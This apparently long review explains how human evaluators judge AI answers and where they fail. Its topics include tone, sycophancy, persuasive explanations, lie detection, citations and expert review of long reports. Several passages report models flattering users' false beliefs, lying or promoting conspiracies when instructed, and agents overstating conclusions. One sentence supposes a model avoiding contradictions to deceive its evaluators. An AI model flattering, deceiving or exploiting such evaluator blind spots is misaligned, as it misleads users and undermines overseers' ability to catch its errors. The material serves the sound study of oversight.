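Grammar and spelling now rarely distinguish one answer from another. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found language errors in fewer than 1% of the outputs they tested, too few to affect the overall ratings. But fluent text can hide other faults. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, created deliberately flawed answers and found that those with factual errors were rated too favorably.

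On Compar:IA, an answer's odds of winning were 16.8% higher with a one-standard-deviation advantage in vocabulary variety, which Zilinskas and colleagues measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50. The effect was larger than that of bold text and had little to do with total length. Standard readability scores added little. Varied wording may make an answer sound more intelligent, but answers with little variety may also repeat the same point.

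Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of complex language by telling models to write either for a child or like an expert. Answers in complex language got slightly higher ratings. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in the complex answers (4.4%) as in the simple ones (5.1%). The researchers checked a sample themselves and found errors in 18.6% of the complex answers and 25.0% of the simple ones, so preferring the complex answers was not clearly a mistake.

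### Assertive tone

In the same experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied how sure the answers sounded. They asked five models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and told them to be either cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritative and persuasive, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers saw the answers but not these instructions. One group rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated tone. The tone ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

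| Hidden instruction on tone | Answers where crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers where the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often, although they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Even if every answer they marked was wrong, they caught at most 57% of the faulty cautious answers and 9% of the faulty authoritative ones. They also missed more cases where an assertive answer misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed what the article reported.

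The exact percentages are uncertain. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers across five styles, so 12.5% represents about six faulty answers. They could see the tone of the answers they were judging, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The hidden instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious models refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally. The table excludes refusals, but the remaining cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses a cleaner method, swapping words such as "perhaps" for words such as "definitely" and assigning the tone at random, whether or not the text contains an error. It cites earlier work in which a confident tone increased trust even in wrong answers.

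Hedging seems to lower evaluators' overall preference for an answer more than expressing certainty raises it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for phrases that express certainty or doubt. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%), so annotators had no general preference for them. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw obscure questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a model's answer. They relied on the model about 90% of the time whether the answer began "I'm certain it's" or "It's", and about 10% when it expressed doubt.

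Marking down hedged answers can be reasonable. When Zhou, Hwang and colleagues prompted models from 2023 to state their confidence on four-option questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt. An evaluator who can't check either answer does better by choosing the confident one. But training on that choice penalizes the model for admitting doubt, whether or not its answer is wrong.

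### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs that human preferences encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' published dataset, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. A regression on these features predicted the human choice correctly about 71% of the time on comparisons not used to fit it.

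No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The regression estimates the effect of agreeing with the user when GPT-4 considered the answers equally truthful, but it doesn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong.

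Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that separation in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by using an LLM to judge whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators from five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

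| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, it won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which weakens the idea that evaluators simply like flattery. The Chatbot Arena result is worrying because voters there favored agreement most strongly when the user's claim about morals or relationships was invalid.

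Those voters were judging answers to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined being the user. People may find it harder to reward a correction of their own views. But the datasets also contain different requests and models, and some categories may have little more than 100 pairs, so a figure could be off by about 13 points. The comparison also doesn't adjust for length or tone. The LLM's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human labels about 92% of the time. People may not notice that a model is flattering them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

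### An easy question in place of a hard one

Checking whether an answer is true takes more effort than seeing whether it is long, neat or confident. Evaluators may therefore substitute an easier question, such as whether the answer sounds knowledgeable, without noticing. Psychologists call this attribute substitution.

In another experiment by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers rated 900 outputs for overall quality, and another marked ten kinds of error in them. Refusals to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Some outputs answered a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression early and let it influence their answers to narrower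 questions. Errors affected the overall rating more when people had to look for them first.

If substitution explains these effects, surface features should matter more when checking is harder. Suppose an evaluator has probability q of working out which of two answers is right, and otherwise picks the more assertive one. The evaluator then always chooses correctly when the right answer is more assertive, but only with probability q when the wrong answer is. The evaluator therefore relies on tone for 10% of verdicts if q is 0.9 and 70% if q is 0.3.

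If the more assertive answer is correct half the time, evaluators who choose it for its tone are as accurate overall as evaluators who guess. But majority votes reduce the noise from guessing, not the bias from a shared reliance on tone.

Sharma and colleagues' second experiment fits the prediction. They wrote 266 common misconceptions as user messages and paired each with two answers, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for misconceptions that a model had rated as more likely to be true. This isn't decisive, because the same drop would appear if some crowdworkers had guessed on those misconceptions or already believed them.

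In Hosking and colleagues' study, an assertive tone led people to miss factual errors and misrepresentations of the request, which take work to find, but it had no significant effect on how they judged relevance or formatting. Repetition is an exception to this pattern. It should be fairly easy to see, yet crowdworkers marked it in only 1.2% of authoritative answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%.

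On Compar:IA, bold text had a much smaller effect on votes after several rounds of conversation than after one, while the effect of varied vocabulary barely changed. People who had engaged longer may have relied less on what they could see at a glance. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed from the start. A direct test would randomly assign both the tone of an answer and how hard it is to check.

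### Adjusting for style

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section. To adjust for length, LMSYS adds a term:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γ × s)))

Here s is A's length advantage in standard deviations, and γ is the estimated effect of one standard deviation. Other style features have their own terms. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes, a gap of 0.41, and its answers always have a length advantage of one standard deviation. If γ is 0.25, the adjusted gap is 0.16, so X would be expected to win 54% of votes if the lengths were equal.

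This calculation removes the whole effect of length. If X's answers are longer because they include a step that Y leaves out, evaluators are right to prefer them, but the regression may attribute the preference to length and lower X's score. If half of the effect came from completeness, the correction should be only 0.125, and X should win 57%. The votes alone can't show which correction is right. LMSYS acknowledges this limitation, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn that controlling for length can remove a useful sign of quality.

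Adjusting for features such as length and formatting can change rankings considerably. After LMSYS adjusted for both, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. On Compar:IA, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the results with other benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better than the unadjusted one. They recommend publishing both.

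The same problem arises when developers try to remove a preference for length from a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues that examined two methods, balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data and scoring length separately. Both weakened the link between length and reward but also made the reward model worse at predicting human preferences. On requests where annotators favored the longer answer, both methods more than doubled the model's failure rate.

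## Can people see through a well-argued wrong answer or a lie?

People often accept a wrong answer when it is well argued, and those who can't check the facts detect lies only slightly better than chance. The surface features in the previous section mostly sway evaluators who don't look closely, but a good argument can also mislead someone who reads every word. Explanations help mainly when they expose an error or make it quick to check.

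### The same claims with and without an explanation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw Wikipedia passages, an explanation from ChatGPT, both, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how accurate people were when its verdict was right and when it was wrong.

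| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people scored 74% with ChatGPT's explanations and 73% with the passages, and they spent one minute per claim with the explanations instead of two and a half. But compared with the passages, the explanations raised scores by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered them by 19 points when it was wrong. If these differences held for other models, explanations would produce higher scores than passages only for a model that was right more than about 70% of the time.

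People who saw the explanation also scored lower than ChatGPT did alone, so they would have done better by copying its verdict every time. But copied verdicts are useless for evaluation because they don't show which of the model's answers are wrong.

Each figure for wrong verdicts comes from only about 70 judgments, and the model dates from 2023. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern before chatbots. It tested 1,626 people with AI systems that were about as accurate as they were. They judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered law school admission test questions. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%.

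Accuracy barely changed because explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. With book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on it less. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, which evaluators rarely do.

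### Visible reasoning in newer models

Many newer models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether traces from DeepSeek R1, a model released in 2025, help people judge its answers. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem, so they chose high school graduates and used problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict.

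Half of the answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers people accepted can be calculated from the accuracy figures Palod and colleagues report. The last column gives d', the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% | 0.6 |
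| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% | 0.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support the second conclusion. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, so people who saw it could distinguish the two about as well as people who saw two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 6, so people accepted about as many answers overall as they did with no explanation. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the differences in the third column could easily be chance. In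 every group, though, people accepted around half of the wrong answers.

Summaries helped least, yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of full traces. But in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found R1's raw traces harder to follow than summaries of them. Knowing more about the subject doesn't guarantee that a justification will help. The mathematics students in Zhu and colleagues' study did no better with the model's justification than without it.

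A reasoning trace can also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents rare cases of misleading reasoning in response to ordinary questions. It concludes that traces are better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. An evaluator who finds no bad step therefore has only weak evidence that the answer is right.

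### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong recommendations partly because checking costs more effort than it seems to be worth. In a simple version of this idea, checking pays if:

chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × cost of missing it > cost of checking

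Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, checking always finds the error, and a missed error costs the evaluator $1. Checking an answer is worth 20 cents, or 48 seconds of work at $15 an hour. An explanation that cuts the checking time from two minutes to 30 seconds makes checking worthwhile. But if the explanation also convinces the evaluator that only 5% of such answers are wrong, checking seems worth 12 seconds, and the evaluator accepts the answer without checking it.

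Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the recommendation was wrong. In the small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In the largest mazes, which took much more work to solve, it led them to accept fewer wrong exits.

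The same path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following the list took too much effort. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results show that explanations can help people catch wrong answers, but mazes are an unusually favorable case. The error was always visible on the path, and the program that colored the path had the wall's location. An explanation of a legal or medical answer can leave out the faulty step or state a false premise as fact. The evaluator may then follow the whole argument and see nothing that looks wrong.

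The format of a model's reasoning also affects how hard it is to check, and people don't necessarily prefer the format that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a single error planted in some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that started with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning, and to high trust combined with little willingness to check. Developers who choose the format evaluators say they like could therefore make the evaluators' verdicts worse.

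### Persuasion and false claims

In text conversations, AI systems can now change people's views more than expert human persuaders can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had either an AI or a human try to persuade people about British policy proposals. The AI moved people's agreement with a proposal 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. It moved agreement 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

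Policy questions have no gold label, and a model could change someone's mind using only accurate facts, so persuasion alone doesn't show that people accept falsehoods. But people barely noticed when the facts were wrong, which is more relevant to evaluation. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot.

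The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. These are group averages, so they don't show how any particular false claim affected a listener. But a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so someone trying to check all 37 claims would have about 23 seconds for each, even if they did nothing else.

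Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were not looking for errors, which evaluators are supposed to do. An automated system did the fact-checking, and its mistakes could have hidden some of the correlation. Among people who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline offers evaluators little protection, because they usually give their verdicts right after reading.

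*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers' instructions allowed the model to lie. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. But arguments against the theory produced more of the largest changes, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguments for it.

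People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it. Those ratings would have favored the misleading model if a developer had used them as feedback.

An older experiment, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), isolated the effect of explaining a false verdict. Its 1,192 participants rated true and false news headlines before and after an AI classified them. Some saw only a deceptive label, such as "false" on a true headline, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones, even though GPT-3 was far less capable than the models developers now ask people to evaluate.

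### How well people detect lies

Psychologists have mostly studied lie detection by asking people to judge whether someone is telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, which gives a d' of only 0.2, where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart.

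In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw only R1's answers accepted right and wrong ones at almost exactly the same rates. The match is a coincidence, but in both cases people had little evidence for telling true from false.

Developers may struggle to recruit evaluators with a talent for spotting lies, because there is little evidence that such people exist. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo found that the best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than the best scores expected if that many people had guessed. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. A developer who tested a large pool of evaluators and hired the top scorers might therefore be choosing people who were merely lucky.

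*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) gives two explanations for such poor results. People may rely on the wrong signs, such as a liar's supposed inability to make eye contact, or there may be few reliable signs to find. Training could solve only the first problem. Research on behavior mainly supports the second explanation, because most of the 158 signs researchers have examined had no systematic link to lying.

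Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people normally assume others are honest without considering the alternative. As *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarizes it, they become suspicious only when something strong disrupts this assumption, such as an inconsistency, a hidden goal or a warning from someone else. Even after they start to consider deception, they may still lean toward believing what they are told.

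An instruction to look for errors is a kind of warning, so it probably makes evaluators less trusting than people in ordinary conversation. But in experiments, warnings have reduced the bias toward belief without eliminating it. Suspicious people also catch more lies but doubt more true statements, so their overall accuracy stays about the same. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in criterion with little change in sensitivity.

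### Why the share of lies matters

People who lean toward belief judge true statements more accurately than lies, which Levine calls the veracity effect. Their overall accuracy therefore depends on the base rate of lies, meaning the share of statements that are lies. The Park-Levine probability model expresses this as a weighted average:

accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

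With Bond and DePaulo's averages of 61% for truths and 47% for lies, the model gives these results:

| Share of lies | Correct judgments | Correct if the judge believed everything | Lies among the statements believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6% | 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 48.4% | 10% | 89% |

The judge has the same ability in every row. When lies are rare, the judge scores higher overall than when they are common, but much lower than someone who believes everything.

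*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments, with 568 people in total, that varied the share of lies. Accuracy changed linearly with that share, as the model predicts, both for people who took part in the conversation and for people who only watched. Most experiments in this field use equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the consequences of this practice.

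Experiments on AI outputs also often use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Palod and colleagues' participants who saw the reasoning trace judged 60% of the answers correctly. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, and participants had accepted right answers and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the experiment, they would have scored 74%. The score would have risen only because the model was right more often. This calculation leaves out the low-prevalence effect, which could make people accept a larger share of the wrong answers.

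### Questioning a model instead of watching it

A model's written answer has no facial expression or tone of voice, but evaluators lose little, because people's behavior is a weak guide to whether they are lying. With a model, unlike a human suspect, evaluators can also ask the same question in several new conversations, where it normally has no access to its earlier answers, and compare the results.

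Comparing a model's answers to the same question works best on errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model gives one particular false answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. At least two of five independent answers will differ 91% of the time. If it gives the false answer 95% of the time, that falls to 23%. Comparing answers can therefore miss a misconception the model learned in training, or a false story it has learned to repeat.

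People respond to contradictions when they notice them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT told one participant that Tesla introduced its first car in 2008, and later changed the year to 2006. Participants who noticed such inconsistencies often asked follow-up questions. Palod and colleagues summarize this research as showing that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies and sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

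Contradictions also helped people in Si and colleagues' experiment. When they correctly overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). One explanation said a claim about a man's death and burial was false, then gave details that confirmed it. Asking ChatGPT to argue both for and against a claim could also expose a weak case. It sometimes reached the same verdict both times, which readers took as a sign that it had no good argument for the other side.

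But a contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. ChatGPT repeated this ranking when arguing for the claim, but correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. A reader who didn't know the answer had to look it up or choose the argument that sounded better, and some chose wrongly. This may be why two-sided arguments lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% on claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation had been right. A later section examines whether more elaborate forms of debate can avoid this problem.

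The contradictions in these experiments came from ordinary mistakes. A model trying to deceive its evaluators might avoid contradicting itself, and comparing its answers would then be less useful than checking its claims against an independent source.

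## How well do people check long answers and multi-step work?

Checking one claim against an independent source may take a few minutes, but a long research report can contain hundreds of claims. People who review long work usually check only part of it, and even specialists reviewing work in their own field miss many errors. Each error is also harder to find in a long report because the evidence for one sentence may be scattered over many pages. Omissions are hard to catch because they leave no text to check. An early mistake can also invalidate everything that depends on it.

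### How missed errors add up

Suppose an output contains ten errors, and an evaluator has an independent 80% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all ten is 0.8^10, or 11%. To have a 90% chance of catching them all, the evaluator would need about a 99% chance of catching each one.

How much missed errors matter depends on how the evaluation is used. Someone who only has to reject bad work needs to find one serious error, and will almost certainly find at least one of the ten. Someone who corrects the work and then relies on it will be relying on work that still contains two errors, on average. The calculation also assumes that missing one error doesn't change the chance of missing another. An evaluator who pays full attention to four outputs out of five and none to the fifth also catches 80% of errors overall, but finds all ten errors in each of the four and none in the fifth.

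False alarms add up too. If an evaluator catches eight of the ten errors but also wrongly doubts 5% of 190 true claims, nine or ten of their objections will be mistaken and eight will be justified.

An evaluator's time limits how many claims they can check. Participants in a study by Si and colleagues took about two and a half minutes to judge a claim using Wikipedia passages they were given. At that pace, checking 200 claims would take more than eight hours, and an evaluator with 50 minutes could check 20 of them. If four of the 200 were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one wrong claim only 35% of the time.

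In multi-step work, a single missed error can ruin the result. The table shows a ten-step task in which each step has a 95% chance of being right and any uncorrected error makes the final result wrong. The reviewer catches and fixes 80% of the errors in the steps they check.

| Steps reviewed | Chance that the final result is right |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Two | 65% |
| All ten | 90% |

An earlier mistake is often not visible in later steps. If the first cell of a budget contains the wrong exchange rate, every total below it can still add up.

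### Do people check citations?

Citations should make checking faster because the reader doesn't have to search for a source, but they help only if the source supports the claim and somebody looks at it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human judges checked early AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 58.7% of Bing Chat's statements and 67.6% of NeevaAI's. On average across the systems tested, 74.5% of citations supported the statement they accompanied.

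Those systems are long out of date, but later studies suggest that users often reward citations even when they are irrelevant. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed votes between answers from models that could search the web. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win, and so did answers with more irrelevant ones, with almost equal estimated effects (0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These are correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways.

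In a randomized experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant links with links from other people's questions.

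People trusted answers with citations more, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. They checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and a "check" meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so they read a source for at most 9.8% of answers. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations (7.55 compared with 7.73).

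Ding and colleagues' participants were not told to look for errors, and paid evaluators would probably check more often. People also seem to be more discriminating in some settings. *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for questions about scientific literature, reports that its users clearly prefer citations that are relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) later analyzed SciArena's data and found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in the variety of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same advantage in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

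Length also mattered less on SciArena than on Search Arena. The published coefficients imply that, between evenly matched models, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length would win about 54% of votes on SciArena and 58% on Search Arena. SciArena's users may know the literature they ask about and so notice misplaced citations more easily, but the two sites also differ in their questions and models.

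### Specialists checking research reports

The best evidence on how well people check long factual reports comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory and public health. Each specialist proposed six questions in an area where they had published as first author, received an AI-written research report on each question, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. They then judged about 40 sampled claims from each of those reports.

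A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers created false test claims by altering sentences from the reports to include the kinds of mistakes models make, such as attributing a finding to the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. The specialists knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four-fifths of the claims were false, so a specialist who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%, if the scoring treated "inconclusive" and "contradictory" alike. Even if the specialists judged every true claim correctly, they caught only about half of the false ones. The peer reviewers described earlier found between a quarter and a third of planted errors, but had to search whole papers for them, while Huang and colleagues pointed the specialists to a sentence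 and asked whether it was true.

Knowing the field was not enough to check the claims, partly because they drew on many papers. Huang and colleagues write that checking a single claim can take hours. Hiring several specialists per report is also often impractical, because few people know the same narrow topic.

Huang and colleagues then changed the task so that an AI checker that disagreed with the current label had to submit its own verdict and evidence, and a specialist decided whether the reasons for the label or for the new verdict were stronger. Over four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Specialists may find it easier to settle a specific dispute than to investigate a claim from scratch. But anyone who accepted every proposal from a very accurate checker would also have scored well, so the increase alone doesn't show that the specialists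 could tell good proposals from bad ones.

Checkers designed for simple facts do poorly on such reports. SAFE, an automated checker from 2024, compares single claims with short passages from web searches. It scored 27.5 points lower than Huang and colleagues' checker, which reads whole documents. Their test may somewhat favor their method, since they used their checkers to help revise the test's labels.

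### Judging a long document in parts

An evaluator who gives a long summary a single score has to combine dozens of small judgments, and people combine them differently. *LongEval* (2023) tested having annotators judge whether each clause of a summary is faithful to the source. On summaries of stories and medical papers, this reduced the standard deviation between annotators' scores, in one case from 18.5 to 6.8. If errors were independent, a developer would need to average seven or eight annotators' whole-summary scores to match the consistency of one annotator's clause-by-clause score.

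Some of that gain in consistency comes from averaging many small verdicts, which reduces noise, and more consistent scores aren't necessarily more accurate. *LongEval* surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the summaries.

Checking a document clause by clause helps evaluators judge what it contains, but they have no clause to mark when something is missing. *FABLES* (2024), a study of book summaries, notes that readers can judge a summary's coherence from the summary alone, but need the source to judge whether it is accurate and covers the right things. Its evaluators had therefore read the books. Someone who hadn't would need many hours to discover that a summary omitted a central event, and if the summary read smoothly, they would have no reason to suspect it.

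Medicine has the same problem with notes that AI systems draft from recordings of appointments. *For the record*, a review of this technology, concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the clinician has to notice what is missing. Checking still helps, and the article cites a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Unlike outside evaluators, clinicians were also at the appointment and may remember what the note leaves out.

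### Professional work

For tasks with no single right answer, researchers usually measure agreement between evaluators. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. Each of the 220 released tasks would take a professional about nine and a half hours on average. Experts in the relevant occupation compared models' work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which, and spent over an hour on each comparison.

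Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Labelers comparing short summaries for OpenAI in 2020 agreed 72% of the time. The material is too different to compare the rates directly, but having experts spend an hour evidently doesn't guarantee more agreement than labelers reach on short summaries.

Graders agreed most often about the weakest models, whose work usually lost to the professional's. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two graders who both usually pick the professional's work will often agree even if they choose independently. As models approach professional quality, chance agreement falls and graders' verdicts become less consistent, at the same time as small differences in quality start to matter.

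Patwardhan and colleagues reduced the noise by collecting 1,980 verdicts per model, nine for each task. If graders made each comparison separately, testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert work. At that pace, labeling a training set the size of MultiPref once would take over 10,000 hours.

The graders' reasons also show that visible faults can count heavily. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and it stood out for layout and appearance. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy but lost mainly because of its formatting. These verdicts may be fair, since clients care about formatting. But the grades could understate errors such as a wrong formula, which a grader may need most of the hour to find, whereas an overlapping text box is obvious at once. The experiment didn't include planted errors, so it didn't measure how many errors graders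 missed.

### Research papers written by agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished conference submissions and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the submissions, and had already spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

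The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering but drew conclusions that their evidence did not support. One had tried a few methods on a problem, failed, and argued that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". To spot that, a reviewer has to know which other methods were worth trying. A reviewer who checked only the reported numbers might have found nothing wrong.

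Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The reviewers assessed only two papers, because this kind of review takes days of a rare specialist's time.

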